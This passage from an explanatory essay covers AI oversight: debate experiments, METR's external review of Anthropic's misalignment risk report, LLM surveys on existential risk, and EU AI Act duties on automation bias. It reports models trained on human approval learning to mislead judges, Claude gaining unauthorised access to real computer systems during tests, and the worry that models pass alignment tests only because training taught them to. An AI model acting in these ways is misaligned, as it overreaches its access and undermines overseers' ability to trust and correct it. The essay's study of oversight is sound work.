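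Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for training larger ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the small model was less similar to it, even after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy. As with mixtures of forecasting models, a somewhat weaker but less similar helper may therefore be more useful than one that closely resembles the system under review.

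Before relying on a helper, the risk manager can test it by giving it the wrong orders from the agent's trial month, mixed with correct ones, and counting how many of the mistakes it catches.

### Critiques and debates

An AI helper can critique an AI's answer and leave the verdict to a person. Two models can also argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Researchers hope that people can recognise a good argument even when they could not have found the answer themselves.

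Early results were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human approval made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. People with limited time became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a long text, and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program.

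Later experiments tested debate on questions where people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Some heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, and others heard a single adviser argue one side. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. On the Covid-19 claims, the improvement was about 15 points for people with mainstream views but about 5 for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

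In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked whether an AI's statements were true. An AI assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found. A hospital could therefore ask its AI assistant for the relevant page of the supplier's contract and leave the conclusion to the pharmacist.

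In most debate experiments, one of the two answers is correct, so the judge only has to choose. But a risk team's worst mistake is to miss a scenario, and two debaters can argue at length about whether the agent is safe without either mentioning the infusion pumps. If both debaters are copies of the same model, neither has knowledge that the other lacks.

### An outside review of a developer's own assessment

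AI developers face the same difficulty when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The report also includes a short section, "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model family, so the reviewer is closely related to the systems under review.

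METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the same argument from outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

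The difference in reasons matters more than the shared conclusion. If the models are safe because they are still too weak to do great harm, the reassurance ends when a much stronger model arrives, but it may last longer if they are safe because training gave them the right aims. A vote between "low" and "high" would have recorded only the agreement. The hospital team could lose the same kind of information if its minutes record that all six specialists rated the agent safe but omit that the engineer trusts its software and the nurse assumes a pharmacist will check every order.

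None of this proves groupthink at Anthropic, because Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a document and did not observe the discussions behind it. Commercial interest, a shared method or honest reasoning from thin evidence could each have led the company to the same text without anyone suppressing a doubt. The review does show that outsiders can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it, which is the kind of challenge Janis wanted outside experts to provide. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

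METR's other reviews found similar gaps between conclusions and evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic's evidence, mainly a survey of 16 of its own staff, did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

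Preparing for an outside review can also uncover facts before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed that set only while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer.

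Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four came from tests that the same partner had built, so the scan is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents.

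METR's status as an outsider is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An auditor with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. People who work in the same building and read the same papers may overlook the same things, though social ties do not make a reviewer wrong, and METR published its criticisms despite them.

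Closer access brings more evidence and probably more of this risk. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR's reviewers could state their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

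In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to pass. Without such a method, a reviewer can compare judgements but cannot check a result, so two groups may agree simply because they share an outlook.

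### 241 models and one answer

A panel may also ask language models about the dangers of AI in general. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey.

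| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 per cent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the models' agreement, because each model's figure is an average over five runs, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's data on variation between runs imply a standard deviation of about 5.8 points for single answers, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' spread.

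Newer models agreed even more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. The average estimate did not clearly change with release date, but differed more with price. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive, so a panel's choice of subscription could nearly double the estimate it receives.

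Kauk does not treat the 241 answers as independent judgements, because they plausibly echo an average of what people have written. Of the models' explanations, 18 per cent mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also considers a more favourable reading, in which newer models agree because they know more about what systems like them can do. The data fit that reading but do not establish it, since shared training data would also lead the models to agree.

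The consequences for expert panels can be worked out roughly. Imagine many panels of six, each drawn at random from the researchers in the survey. The panels' averages would have a standard deviation of 23 / √6 = 9.4 points. Now let each panel consult one of the 241 models, and let every member move 40 per cent of the way towards its answer. The spread between panels falls to

√((0.6 × 9.4)² + (0.4 × 4.6)²) = 5.9 points

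and the average estimate drops from 16.2 to 13.8 per cent. A government that compared the panels' reports would see experts converging. Yet unless the models know something that the researchers do not, the panels would have learned nothing. If their reports then entered the training data of later models, those models would have still more text to echo.

The range of scenarios would probably narrow too. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from four options, and 88 per cent of the answers named loss of control over AI. About 1 per cent named organisational failures, a category that includes companies suppressing internal concerns about risk. Panels that took their priorities from the models would spend little time on the failure that Janis studied.

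### The legal duty to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

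These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Whether an agent that orders medicines would count as high-risk depends on what the hospital lets it do.

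Even then, Article 14 would cover the staff who supervise the agent in daily use. It was not written for a team that uses a chatbot to review the agent beforehand, and it does not mention mistakes that two AI systems share. Awareness is also a weak defence, as the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks guard against one person deferring to the machine and against the second person deferring to the first.
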